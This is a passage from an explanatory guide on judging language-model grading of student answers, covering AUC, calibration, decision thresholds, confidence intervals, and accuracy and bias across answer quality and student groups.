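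They also reject the idea that one AUC value is good enough everywhere. Published verbal scales don't agree on one. An AUC of 0.75 is "acceptable" on the scale Burleigh uses and "poor" in *Use of ROC curves in clinical and experimental studies*. That paper also makes a common mistake when it says that an AUC of 0.7 "indicates a 70% likelihood of correctly classifying the case". AUC measures how often a model ranks pairs of cases correctly, not how often it classifies single cases correctly. With a threshold of 0.50, the model in the example labels five of the eight answers correctly, or 62.5%, although its AUC is 0.72.

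### What an AUC of 0.85 means for 1,000 students

Suppose a model has an AUC of 0.85, which both of those scales rate "good" or better. Suppose also that its numbers follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution in each group, those who need help and those who don't, with equal spread. A school wants to flag no more than 10% of the students who don't need help, which means a specificity of 90%. A formula in *Correcting AUC for Measurement Error* then gives the sensitivity:

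1. With equal spread, AUC = Φ(d ÷ √2). Here d is the distance between the two groups' averages in standard deviations, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. An AUC of 0.85 gives d = 1.466.
2. For 90% specificity, the threshold must be 1.282 standard deviations above the average of the students who don't need help.
3. That is 0.184 below the average of the students who do. Sensitivity is Φ(0.184), or about 57%.

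If 50 of 1,000 students need help, the model finds about 29 of them and wrongly flags 95 others. Its precision is about 23%. Other thresholds give different results with the same AUC (precision calculated before rounding):

| Specificity | Sensitivity | Found, of 50 | Wrongly flagged, of 950 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 73% | 37 | 190 | 16% |
| 90% | 57% | 29 | 95 | 23% |
| 95% | 43% | 21 | 48 | 31% |
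| 99% | 19% | 10 | 10 | 51% |

AUC doesn't indicate which row to choose, and it doesn't reflect the base rate. If 500 of the 1,000 students needed help, the threshold in the second row would correctly flag 287 of them and wrongly flag 50 others, for a precision of 85%.

An AUC of 0.85 doesn't guarantee even the second row, which assumes that the numbers are equally spread out for students who need help and those who don't. If the numbers for students who need help are half as spread out as the others', the same AUC and specificity give a sensitivity of only 40%, or 20 students found. If they are twice as spread out, sensitivity is 70%, or 35 found. In the first case, the model reaches the same AUC because it does better at lower thresholds, where it finds nearly every student who needs help but also flags half of those who don't. Few schools would use it that way, but that part of the curve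 counts towards the AUC as much as any other.

One remedy is *partial AUC*, which covers only the range of false positive rates a school would accept. Baker and colleagues recommend it even when the school has already picked a threshold, because a model that also works well at nearby thresholds is more likely to keep working well when next year's answers are a little different.

Pooling questions can inflate AUC, just as it can inflate kappa, so a school needs a separate figure for each question and criterion. Suppose 80% of students need help with one question and 20% with another, and equal numbers answer each. A program could give every answer to the first question a score of 0.8 and every answer to the second a score of 0.2, without reading any of them. Its AUC would be 0.80 across both questions combined but 0.50 within each. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) found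 a similar effect when predicting which tasks AI agents would complete. A predictor that treated all tasks as equally difficult still reached an AUC of 0.715, because some agents are better than others.

### Calibration

A model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match actual frequencies, so that about 30 of every 100 students given a 0.30 probability of needing help do need it. AUC does not measure calibration. *A Modified AUC for Training Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) gives an example in which a positive case with a probability of 0.0002 and a negative case with a probability of 0.0001 produce a perfect AUC. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) makes the same point about a model that inflates all its confidences equally.

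Ranking can improve while calibration gets worse. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, estimated the probability that a student would get the next step of a problem right. Its estimates were too high by 0.325 on average. With more context in the prompt, AUC rose from 0.528 to 0.572, but the average overestimate grew to 0.468.

The usual measure of calibration is *expected calibration error* (ECE). It groups predictions with similar confidence, finds the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of predictions that were right, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a model makes 100 predictions. It makes 80 with a confidence of 0.95, and 90% of them are right. It makes the other 20 with a confidence of 0.70, and half of them are right. The gaps are 0.05 and 0.20, so ECE is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.08.

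Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues report both measures for confidence in the model's own labels. The averages below are for their four larger models, on university chemistry answers and two sets of short science answers:

| Source of confidence | AUC: chemistry | AUC: SciEntsBank | AUC: Beetle | ECE: chemistry | ECE: SciEntsBank | ECE: Beetle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.612 | 0.639 | 0.635 | 0.150 | 0.121 | 0.156 |
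| Five votes | 0.563 | 0.550 | 0.539 | 0.218 | 0.198 | 0.249 |
| Token probability | 0.644 | 0.657 | 0.618 | 0.250 | 0.215 | 0.262 |

Token probability ranked the labels best on two of the three sets but was badly calibrated on all three. Stated confidence was better calibrated on every set. Votes did worst at ranking, despite costing five times as much. All the AUCs are low, so none of these signals separated right from wrong labels well. However, the models are older and smaller than the best ones on sale in December 2026, and Burleigh's AUCs for stated confidence in spring 2026 were all higher than those in the table.

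A low average error can hide a large error in one confidence range. Cong and colleagues tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from 2025, on short science answers. Vote share had the lowest ECE, 0.029, but in one range it was off by 0.279. Combining the model's signals with a measure of how often people gave similar answers different labels reduced the largest gap to 0.100, with an ECE of 0.044. Both this method and *Platt scaling*, which fits an S-shaped curve to convert a model's raw numbers into better probabilities, need human-scored answers. The researchers used the same 450 or so for both.

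### Choosing a threshold by cost

If the probabilities are calibrated, a school can calculate the threshold from the harm each kind of error does. Let p be the probability that a student needs help, C_FP the harm of flagging a student who doesn't, and C_FN the harm of missing one who does.

1. Flagging the student is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP.
2. Not flagging the student has an expected cost of p × C_FN.
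3. Flagging is cheaper when (1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN. Rearranged, this is

p > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

If the two errors are equally bad, a teacher should check any student whose probability of needing help is above 0.50. If an unnecessary check takes the teacher 3 minutes and a missed student later needs 27 extra minutes of catching up, the threshold falls to 3 ÷ (3 + 27), or 0.10, so the teacher should check some students who probably don't need help. In the worked case with 1,000 students, that threshold corresponds to a specificity of about 89% if the probabilities are calibrated. The errors would then take up about 14 hours of teaching time, compared with 15 hours at a specificity of 80% or 95%, 19 hours at 99%, and 22.5 hours if the school flagged nobody.

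The formula fails if the probabilities are wrong. A second model could rank the students in the same order, and so have the same AUC of 0.85, but never give a probability below 0.30. A threshold of 0.10 would then flag all 1,000 students, and the 950 unnecessary checks would take 47.5 hours, more than twice the time lost by not using the model.

A change in the base rate can also make calibrated probabilities wrong. If the distribution of numbers within each group stays the same, you can correct each probability by multiplying its odds, p ÷ (1 − p), by the new base-rate odds divided by the old ones. A probability of 0.40 that was right when 25% of students needed help falls to about 0.095 when only 5% do, which is just below the threshold.

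A school that doesn't trust the probabilities can skip the formula, try several thresholds on human-scored answers and choose the one whose mistakes do the least total harm. It should then check that threshold on fresh answers, for the same reason it should check a prompt on them. Agreeing on how much harm each kind of mistake does is often harder, since minutes of teaching time only roughly measure what a missed student loses.

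### How testing on extremes inflates AUC

The choice of test answers can raise AUC considerably. In *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring*, Abdulsalam and Aroyehun (2025) used classifiers to rate 2,444 messages from human and AI tutors on features such as politeness and pressing students to explain their reasoning. The classifiers were fine-tuned encoders, not prompted language models, and they labelled tutors' messages instead of students' answers, but their AUC can also depend on which examples are chosen for the test.

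The researchers validated each classifier on 50 messages that they labelled by hand, the 25 with the highest outputs and the 25 with the lowest. AUC on these messages ranged from 0.614 for the classifier that detected pressing for accuracy to 0.827 for the one that detected restating what the student had said. The sample left out about 98% of the messages, including all those with borderline outputs.

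A calculation assuming normal distributions shows how much this can matter. Suppose a classifier has an AUC of 0.65 on all 2,444 messages, and half of them are positive. About 20 of the 25 highest-scoring messages would be positive, compared with about 5 of the 25 lowest-scoring, and AUC on those 50 would be about 0.83. Under the same assumptions, an AUC of 0.614 on the extremes would correspond to about 0.55 overall, barely better than guessing. Abdulsalam and Aroyehun disclose how they chose the messages. Their check shows that high and low outputs mean different things, but it can't show how well the classifiers rank ordinary messages, which the study's regressions rely on.

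The paper also reports F1 scores for three of the features on the full test set from the classroom transcripts used to train the classifier. Pressing for accuracy had the highest F1 (0.84) and restating the lowest (0.67), the reverse of their order by AUC on the tutoring messages. F1 and AUC measure different things, so the orders needn't match, but good results on the original transcripts didn't guarantee good results on the tutoring messages.

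Leaving out answers that are borderline for human graders has a similar effect. *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests* (Einhauser, Peterhoff and colleagues, 2021) compared Covid antibody tests with a laboratory reference in 856 people. Excluding the 241 people with middling reference values raised every test's sensitivity, by nearly 10 percentage points for one test and to 100% for another. A school that tested a model only on answers its teachers found easy to label would inflate the model's results in the same way.

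If teachers check only flagged answers, they learn the precision but not how many students the model missed. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies* describes a medical version of this problem, in which only men with a high result on a prostate test have a biopsy. The simplest solution is to check some unflagged answers at random and weight them. If a school checks all 100 flagged answers and 90 of the 900 unflagged ones, each of those 90 should count ten times. *Evaluating and comparing biomarkers* found in simulations that ignoring such weights made AUC 5–15% too high or too low. Weighting can't correct a sample made up only of extremes, because the answers in the middle had no chance of selection.

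### Precision-recall curves

A *precision-recall curve* plots precision against recall (sensitivity). Unlike the ROC curve, it shows directly what share of flags would be wrong. A common summary is the average of the precision values at the points where each positive is first flagged. For the eight answers, precision is 100% at A, 100% at B, 60% at D and 57% at G, which gives an average of 0.79.

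If there were ten times as many students who didn't need help, with the same spread of numbers, AUC would still be 0.72, but precision at D and G would fall to 13% and 12%, and the average to 0.56. The model would be no worse. The average from guessing would also fall, from about 0.50 to 0.09, so areas under precision-recall curves are comparable only at the same base rate.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that precision-recall curves are not always better than AUC when positives are rare, although many papers say they are. If a model ranks a negative just above a positive, correcting that mistake raises AUC by the same amount anywhere in the list, but it raises the area under the precision-recall curve more near the top. The choice of measure should therefore depend on how the school will use the ranking. Mistakes at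 the top matter most if a teacher will see only the ten highest-ranked students, while mistakes lower down matter more if the school is more worried about missing someone, however rare the problem is.

Because precision-recall area emphasizes the top of the ranking, it can also favor the group with more positive cases. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups in which 5% and 1% of cases were positive. Choosing models by precision-recall area mainly improved the ranking within the 5% group and sometimes made it worse within the 1% group, while choosing by AUC improved both about equally. Results on real data were mixed when the two groups had similar proportions of positive cases.

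### Confidence intervals

AUC needs a confidence interval, and its width depends mostly on how many answers have the rarer label. In the worked case, a test on 1,000 answers would give a 95% interval of roughly 0.80 to 0.90 with 50 positives, and about 0.82 to 0.88 with 250. A test on 100 answers with only five positives could give an AUC anywhere from below 0.70 to almost 1.

A perfect result on a small test is weak evidence that a system is reliable. *An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment* reports an AUC of 1.000 on 15 texts, ten of which broke the rules. The system also labelled all 15 correctly, but the paper notes that its true accuracy could still be as low as 80%.

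When students answer several questions, each student's answers aren't independent, and ignoring this usually makes the confidence interval too narrow. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues avoided this with a *bootstrap*. They drew students at random, allowing repeats, kept each student's answers together, and recalculated the results. They did this 1,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval. To compare two models, a school should calculate the difference between their AUCs in each redrawn sample, because both models scored the same answers and some of the chance variation cancels out.

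## Which answers and which students are scored less accurately

Accuracy, kappa and AUC average over all the answers in a test. A model with a good average can still be unreliable on half-right answers, or for students who write informally or in a second language. A school can find these weaknesses only by breaking down its test results by answer quality and student group.

### Partly correct answers

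In the biology study, the GPT models disagreed with the expert on an average of 1.4 to 1.7 of the ten criteria per answer. Much of this disagreement was on partly correct answers. Gurin Schleifer and colleagues grouped the 152 students' answers to each question by how many criteria the expert had marked as met, then counted how many of the ten labels each of the other raters got wrong. Each prompted model labelled every criterion three times, and the majority label was used. Each cell gives the average number of wrong labels on the smoking question, then on the anaemia question.

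| Criteria met | Second expert | Fine-tuned encoder | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 / 0 | 0.09 / 0.17 | 0.60 / 0.29 | 1.10 / 0.71 | 0.80 / 5.57 |
| 2 | 0.08 / 0.50 | 0.23 / 0.75 | 0.64 / 0.57 | 1.32 / 0.57 | 0.64 / 5.14 |
| 4 | 0.45 / 0.14 | 1.27 / 0.86 | 2.17 / 2.62 | 2.25 / 2.50 | 1.33 / 4.25 |
| 6 | 0.43 / 0.50 | 0.91 / 1.29 | 2.43 / 2.78 | 2.96 / 2.61 | 1.61 / 4.06 |
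| 8 | 0.12 / 0.42 | 0.56 / 1.23 | 1.38 / 1.82 | 1.38 / 1.32 | 0.88 / 2.70 |
| 10 | 0.09 / 0.09 | 0.27 / 1.18 | 0.18 / 0 | 0.09 / 0 | 0.09 / 2.18 |

Both GPT models averaged more than two wrong labels out of ten on answers that met four to seven criteria. They made almost no errors on complete answers, and on the anaemia question they scored those more accurately than the fine-tuned encoder did. The encoder also made more errors on answers that met a middling number of criteria, but it never averaged more than 1.5. The second expert showed no such pattern and averaged fewer than 0.7 errors at every level of completeness. The 152 students are spread over 11 levels, so each average covers only about 14 answers and is imprecise, but errors rise at the middle levels on both questions.

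The changing mix of met and unmet criteria can't by itself explain the rise in errors. If a model wrongly credited a fixed share of the unmet criteria and wrongly rejected a fixed share of the met ones, its errors would follow a straight line from the top of the table to the bottom. For GPT-5.2 on the anaemia question, that line would run from 0.71 to 0 and pass through about 0.36 for answers that met five criteria. The actual figure for those answers is 2.33, so individual criteria must be harder for the model to judge in them.

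Claude Opus 4.5 was the best prompted model on the smoking question but the worst on the anaemia question at every level. At the two ends of the scale, its errors can go in only one direction, because a wrong label adds a point to an answer that met no criteria and removes one from an answer that met them all. Anaemia answers worth 0 got about 5.6 points on average, and those worth 10 got about 7.8. The average gap between them was therefore about 2.2 points instead of 10.

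Adding examples to the prompt reduced, but did not eliminate, GPT-4o's errors on answers that met four to six criteria. With only two examples, it averaged at least three wrong labels on these answers. With six to ten, it averaged between two and three. The researchers picked the examples at random, half of them meeting the criterion and half not. They suggest testing whether examples from mid-quality answers would help more.

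Errors on partly correct answers matter for teaching because these are the answers for which a teacher most needs to know which criteria were met. A student who met all ten criteria needs no help, and one who met none needs to go over the whole topic again, but a student who met five needs help with the five they missed. If two or three criteria are scored wrongly, the total may still look right because wrongly given and wrongly denied points cancel out, but the student may get a hint about something they already understand. Gurin Schleifer and colleagues add that students with partial understanding often make better use of feedback than weaker students do, and that a wrong verdict on a correct part of an answer may be especially confusing.

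The study covers only two similar questions, answered in Hebrew and scored with one rubric. The second expert had already scored some of the earlier answers alongside the first and went over the rubric again before the test, so the two probably agreed more than two ordinary teachers would. The prompts were written for GPT-4o, which may have made GPT-5.2 and Claude less accurate. Better prompts or newer models could reduce the rise in the middle, but the study can't show by how much.

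GPT-4o's accuracy varied with the official mark in a study of Finland's national school-leaving exam. Jauhiainen and Garagorry Guerra (2026), in *Evaluating Open-Ended High-Stakes Examinations with LLMs*, had the model mark 1,016 answers from autumn 2023 to a 15-point question asking students to describe three types of rainfall. They gave it the official marking guidelines and relevant textbook passages, had it mark each answer five times, and used its most common mark. That mark was at least three points away from the official one on 2% of the answers worth 0, 45% of those worth 6, 14% of those worth 12 and 28% of those worth 15.

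### Essays at the top and bottom

Essays that receive one overall mark can show the opposite pattern, with the largest errors at the ends of the scale. OpRaise, a project led by the University of Cambridge, tested AI marking on 761 psychology essays by 125 undergraduates at three English universities. *AI in University Assessment*, from Cambridge's own AI programme, ai@cam, reports that the models' marks were too close to the middle of the scale, and that the models did worst at grade boundaries and on the strongest and weakest work. The models were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, according to *AI与人* (张, 2026), a report in a Chinese science newspaper. On average, they marked an essay a few points too low if human markers had given it 75, a first-class mark, and a few points too high if human markers had given it 50.

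The two patterns are compatible. When answers are scored against a checklist, those that contain every item or none require little judgment, and the doubtful cases lie in between. A marker who is unsure about a whole essay can give it a middling mark, which will be nearly right if the essay is middling but far too low if it is outstanding. Because errors may be concentrated at different scores on different tasks, a school should calculate the average error at each human score separately for each task.

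When a model bunches its marks toward the middle, its agreement with human markers also depends on which students took the test. Durham University's *Using AI for marking* reports that the models put 63% of the Cambridge essays in the right degree class, compared with 53% at Nottingham and 35% at Manchester Metropolitan. A model that favours middling marks will agree more often with a university that awards a lot of them, and the essays or marking standards may also have differed, so these percentages don't show that the models understood the Cambridge essays better.

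### Generous and strict models

There is no general rule for whether language models mark generously or harshly. GPT-4.1 was far too generous to Estonia's twelfth-graders, and Gurin Schleifer and colleagues cite two earlier studies, one on introductory physics and one on Finnish university courses, in which GPT-4 was too lenient. In the Finnish school exam, GPT-4o's mark was higher than the official one 54% of the time and lower 23% of the time. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) reports the same tendency in a study with a co-author at Cardiff University.

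Other models are too strict. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* tested five open-weight models from 2024 and 2025, three versions of Llama 3.1 and two of GPT-OSS, without giving them any scored examples. On ELLIPSE, the collection of essays by English learners, every model's scores were too low on average. On a scale from 1 to 5, the scores from Llama 3.1 70B, the best model, were 0.12 points too low on cohesion, 1.04 too low on grammar and 1.05 too low on conventions such as punctuation. The prompts didn't say how old the writers were or that they were learning English, which human raters often take into account. The paper suggests that the models may have scored the essays against the standard of an ideal native speaker.

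A school can correct for severity by having people score a sample, calculating how far the model's scores fall below theirs on average, and adding that difference to every model score. The paper recommends this correction. For most combinations of model, criterion and prompt on ELLIPSE, five essays were enough to detect that the model was too strict. On the other two collections, one combination in ten needed more than about 175 essays, because the average error was small compared with the variation from essay to essay.

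Detecting a scoring error takes far fewer essays than measuring it precisely. The published figures for Llama 3.1 70B on grammar imply that the gap between its scores and human scores had a standard deviation of about 0.63 points. With five essays, the 95% interval around an average gap of 1.04 points would run from about 0.3 to 1.8, which excludes zero but is too wide to show how much to add to the model's scores. With 50 essays, it would run from about 0.9 to 1.2. Each criterion needs its own correction, since adding a point for cohesion as well as grammar would make the cohesion scores much too high. Errors on separate criteria can also cancel out in the total. Times Higher Education reports that overall marks in the Cardiff study were fairly close to human marks on average, but marks on individual criteria differed considerably.

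### Why correcting the average does not fix the order

Suppose three essays deserve 2, 3 and 4 points, and a model gives them 2, 1 and 3. The model's scores are one point too low on average. Adding one point to every score makes them 3, 2 and 4, which corrects the average. But adding the same number to every score doesn't change their order, so the first student still ranks above the second, who wrote the better essay.

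The grammar scores show how much a correction can achieve. Llama 3.1 70B's scores had a QWK of only 0.20 with the human scores, and their standard deviation was 0.54, compared with 0.69 for the human scores.

1. If the model's scores were shuffled among the essays, the average squared gap would be 0.69² + 0.54² + 1.04², or 1.85.
2. A QWK of 0.20 means that the actual average squared gap was about 80% of that, or 1.47.
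3. Adding 1.04 points to every score takes 1.04², or 1.08, off both figures. That leaves 0.77 and 0.39.
4. The new QWK is 1 − 0.39 ÷ 0.77, or about 0.49.

The correction more than doubles QWK without changing how the model ranks the essays. The remaining disagreement comes almost entirely from that ranking. More human-scored essays would make the correction more precise but would not improve the ranking. On another collection, the same model's average content score was within 0.02 points of the human average, so there was nothing to correct, but QWK was still only 0.41.

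A model that scores weak answers too high and strong answers too low needs a different correction for each. On Finnish answers with an official score of 6 points, GPT-4o gave a higher score 83% of the time and never a lower one. On those with an official score of 14, it gave a lower score 69% of the time. Subtracting a point from every score would therefore make scores more accurate for the first group but less accurate for the second. Stretching the scores away from the average can restore their spread, but it also enlarges the errors and doesn't change the students' ranking.

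### Comparing groups of students

A severity error can also differ between groups of students. The simplest check is to calculate the standardised mean difference separately for each group. If it is +0.2 for one group and −0.2 for another of equal size, the overall figure is zero and doesn't show the problem. The check compares each group's scores with human scores for the same group, so the result isn't affected if one group writes better than another.

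A model that pulls scores towards the middle can fail this check even if it scores equally good essays the same way, whichever group wrote them. Suppose it moves every score a fifth of the way towards 3.5. A group that averages 4.0 with human markers would then average 3.9, and one that averages 3.0 would average 3.1. If the standard deviation is 0.8, these differences are about −0.13 and +0.13 standard deviations.

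Comparing error rates at the same human score avoids that problem. For a yes/no criterion, a school would check how often the model denied credit to answers that deserved it in each group, and how often it gave credit to answers that didn't. For essays, it would compare the model's scores across groups for students whose essays got the same human score. The largest recent audit of this kind compared students with different first languages.

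### First language and essay scores

*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) tested Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, on 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, an English test for university applicants. Speakers of 11 first languages wrote the essays in 2006 and 2007, with 1,100 essays per language. The model had been fine-tuned on 480 scored essays about two other questions, so the results may not apply to models that are only prompted. It gave scores from 0 to 5 in half-point steps, but the public collection gives the human scores only as three bands: low (1 to 2), medium (2.5 to 3.5) and high (4 to 5).

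The model put 78% of the essays in the right band, and the figure barely varied by first language, from 76% for Italian to 80% for Turkish. Within the bands, the differences were much larger:

| First language | Low essays in the right band | Medium | High | All essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 20% (only 15 essays) | 64% | 86% | 76.5% |
| Japanese | 64% | 92% | 52% | 79.1% |

The model was slightly more accurate overall on essays by Japanese speakers than on those by German speakers. But it put almost half of the Japanese speakers' high-band essays in a lower band, compared with one in seven of the German speakers'. Its high accuracy on the Japanese speakers' low- and medium-band essays is partly due to the same tendency to give their essays lower scores.

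Similar differences appeared between regions. Within each band, essays by speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish got higher scores than essays by speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The gap was widest among medium essays, at 0.33 points, compared with 0.30 among high essays and 0.21 among low ones. The 11 languages ranked in nearly the same order in every band, with rank correlations from 0.88 to 0.96, so chance can't explain the order. German speakers' scores were 0.55 standard deviations above their band's average, and Japanese and Korean speakers' were 0.34 below.

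Gayed found that speakers of the languages that appeared most often in the 480 training essays did not get higher scores. Spanish and Korean had similar numbers of essays, 52 and 56, but Spanish speakers scored above average and Korean speakers below, so a simple lack of exposure is an unlikely explanation. The training essays could still be a cause. If most of the Korean speakers' training essays had low scores, the model could have learned to treat phrasing typical of Korean speakers as a sign of a weak essay.

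Gayed summarises an earlier study with a similar result for German speakers, in which Liu, Qi and Lu (2025) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and tested it on 880 essays from the same collection by speakers of four languages. The model was more generous than the human raters to all four groups, and most of all to German speakers, with a standardised mean difference of +0.29. That is almost three times the stricter limit of 0.10 that the 2012 benchmarks set for a single group of students. Squeezed scores are an unlikely cause, because squeezing would normally lower the scores of a strong group like the German speakers. However, some of the comparisons relied on very few essays, including only four low-scoring essays by German speakers.

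### How much of the gap could be real

Gayed leaves open whether the gap is bias. A medium essay can have a human score of 2.5 or 3.5, and the public data don't show which. Of the European-language essays, 43% were high and 7% low, compared with 22% and 15% of the East Asian ones. The medium European-language essays were therefore probably nearer the top of the band on average, so a fair scorer would give them slightly higher scores.

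A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If the human scores in each region follow a bell curve that matches its shares of low, medium and high essays, the averages would be about 3.6 for the European languages and 3.1 for the East Asian ones. The curves also give the expected gap between the two regions within each band.

Errors in the human scores add to the expected gap. An essay that got a 3 in a group averaging 3.6 is more likely to have had harsh raters than one that got a 3 in a group averaging 3.1. The first essay is therefore slightly better on average, and a perfect scorer would give it a higher score. The table shows the gaps that a perfect scorer would produce, depending on how much of the variation in human scores within each region is error.

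| Band | Gap in the model's scores | Perfect scorer, no human error | One-fifth error | One-third error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Medium | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| High | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.27 |

With one-fifth error, real differences would account for about half of the gap in the low and medium bands and three-quarters of it in the high band. With one-third error, roughly the level on ELLIPSE when two raters' scores are averaged, real differences would account for most of the gap. These estimates assume bell curves, and a fair model that compressed its scores as this one does would show smaller gaps than a perfect scorer. I think the audit makes some bias likely, but the published gaps probably overstate it.

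### Changing only the writing style

Researchers can avoid the problem of unequal essays by giving a model two versions of the same answer that differ in one respect. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote correct answers to 20 maths questions, 20 programming tasks and 20 essay questions. They then wrote three more versions of each answer, one with grammar mistakes, one in informal language and one imitating a non-native speaker. One maths rewrite begins "u gotta subtract 5 from both sides". Two open-weight models from 2024 scored all 240 texts from 1 to 10. The researchers prompted the models to judge only the content and not to penalise grammar, spelling, style or informal language.

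On the essays, both models took off points anyway:

| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | −1.90 | −1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | −1.35 | −0.90 |
| Grammar mistakes | −0.60 | −0.30 |

The paper reports an effect size of 4.25 for the largest penalty, which was for informal writing. This is the average loss, 1.90 points, divided by the standard deviation of the 20 losses, about 0.45. It means that nearly every essay lost about two points, not that informal writing would move a student 4.25 standard deviations down the class. The average loss is the more useful figure. A penalty of 1.90 points on a ten-point scale would be a serious problem in any subject where style isn't supposed to count.

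In maths and programming, the only clear style penalty was in maths, where Qwen took off 0.40 points for non-native phrasing. That is reassuring about correct answers, but both models gave most of the maths answers nearly full marks, and the experiment had no badly flawed answers in any subject. Style may matter more when a maths answer is half right and its score depends on how the model interprets it.

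The essay result also needs some caution because Jadhav and colleagues wrote the essays and the rewrites themselves, and nobody outside the team checked that each rewrite made its argument as fully and precisely as the original. Casual wording can blur a point, and a marker could fairly deduct marks for that. Real students also mix these features and usually use them less heavily. Still, the instruction to ignore style clearly didn't remove the penalty, so a school shouldn't assume that the similar line in the sample prompt for the anaemia question works.

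A school can run the same test on its own prompt. It could rewrite 50 real answers in the styles its students use and have two teachers confirm that the content hasn't changed. It would then score both versions several times to see whether style changes the scores more than they ordinarily vary between runs.

### One essay with two labels

Hardy used the same method to look for racial bias, but with a single essay. ChatGPT scored a third-grader's essay twice, with prompts that differed only in whether they described the student as "White" or "Black". It gave the essay 1 point out of 2 when the student was described as White and 0 when the student was described as Black. Its feedback mentioned "several" spelling and grammar errors in the first case and "numerous" ones in the second.

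This example illustrates what bias could look like, but it can't establish how often bias happens or whether the label caused the difference. If two runs of the same prompt gave different scores to 10% of essays, about one pair in 20 would differ in this direction by luck. Estimating the bias would require hundreds of essays, each scored with both labels. If 500 essays produced 60 pairs with different scores, about 30 should favour each label if there were no bias. A split at least as uneven as 40 to 20, in either direction, would then occur by luck only about 1% of the time.

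Schools can easily avoid this risk by leaving names and background details out of the prompt, but the answer itself can still contain cues, such as the student's dialect. Hardy cites research in which language models showed bias in response to African American English. Testing whether dialect affects scores requires rewritten answers like those of Jadhav and colleagues, preferably produced by people who speak the dialect.

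### Finnish answers in English

Language models learn from far more English than Finnish text, so they may score Finnish answers less accurately. Jauhiainen and Garagorry Guerra tested this with GPT-4o. They had another language model translate the answers into English, and an author fluent in both languages checked the translations. With the original Finnish, 75% of GPT-4o's marks were within two points of the official ones. The paper reports that translation raised this to 85%.

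The comparison is biased against Finnish because the researchers translated only the 254 answers on which the model had been off by at least three points. After translation, it was off by two points or less on about 100 of them. The other 762 answers kept their original marks, so the comparison leaves out any that translation would have made less accurate. If translation had pushed the error to three points or more on 13% of those, there would have been no net benefit.

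When the 254 answers were translated into English, 53% of them moved closer to the official mark and only 15% moved further away. Some would probably have moved closer if they had been marked again in Finnish, because a few of the original marks were off partly by chance. Marking each answer five times limits how many, so translation probably helped on some answers, but the study can't show how much it would help across a whole exam. Jauhiainen and Garagorry Guerra could find out by translating all 1,016 answers and marking the 254 again in Finnish. Even then, translation may tidy up a student's wording, so a better mark wouldn't necessarily mean that the model understands English better than Finnish.

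### Model bias, rater bias or a real difference

When a model scores one group lower than another on answers that human raters scored the same, the model or the raters may be biased, or the groups' answers may differ in quality within that score. A comparison with one set of human scores can't show which explanation is right. If the raters undervalue essays with East Asian phrasing and the model does the same, checks against their scores won't reveal the bias. If only the raters are biased, a fair model will look too generous to the students they undervalue.

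Different kinds of data help with each explanation:

| Data to collect | Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Exact human scores and extra independent ratings | The gap disappears among essays with the same, more precise score | A real difference within the band, or a bias that raters and model share |
| Two versions of each essay, one without typical first-language phrasing, scored by the model | The edited version gets a higher score | The model reacts to the phrasing |
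| The same pairs, scored by people who see only one version of each | People also score the edited version higher | The raters react to the phrasing too |
| Another measure of the same skill, such as later coursework | Students with equal model scores do better in one group than in the other | The model underrates that group, unless the other measure is biased |

Gayed says the exact scores and an independent second rating would settle the question for the TOEFL essays. I would also use the edited pairs, because extra ratings can't reveal a bias that all the raters share.

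Letting phrasing affect a score is unfair only if the test isn't meant to measure phrasing. On an English test, unidiomatic sentences can justify a lower score, though the penalty should match the rubric. On the anaemia question, they shouldn't affect the score, because the criterion concerns energy production. The people who edit the essays therefore need to know which features the rubric counts and leave those unchanged.

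The checks also need very different amounts of data. If the standard deviation of the gaps between model and human scores is about three-quarters that of the scores themselves, comparing two groups' standardised mean differences to within 0.10 takes about 430 human-scored answers from each group, which few schools have. Edited pairs need far fewer because each answer is compared with its own edited version. Jadhav and colleagues needed only 20 essays to measure Llama's penalty for informal language to within about 0.2 points.

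## Which decisions the labels can support

A school still has to decide how to use its model's labels, even if it finds that they match human labels well for the whole class and for each group of students.

### From an answer to an action

To judge whether scores can support a decision, testing specialists write a *validity argument*, which lists each inference from a student's answer to the decision, with the evidence for it. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes the version developed by the measurement theorist Michael Kane. The school first states what it wants to conclude from the scores and what it will do as a result. It then tests each inference, and if the evidence supports only a weaker conclusion, it must adopt that one instead.

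For the student who got a 0 for energy production on the anaemia question, the chain might look like this:

1. *From the answer to the label.* The student's words deserve a 0 under the rubric. A comparison with reference labels tests this.
2. *From the label to similar questions.* The student would also leave energy out of other answers, such as one about smoking and exercise. Testing this takes several questions.
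3. *From the scores to understanding.* The student doesn't know how a shortage of oxygen limits energy, and didn't simply write too little. A follow-up question or a short interview tests this.
4. *From understanding to action.* A hint about what cells use oxygen for will help. The best test is to compare students who get the hint with similar students who don't.

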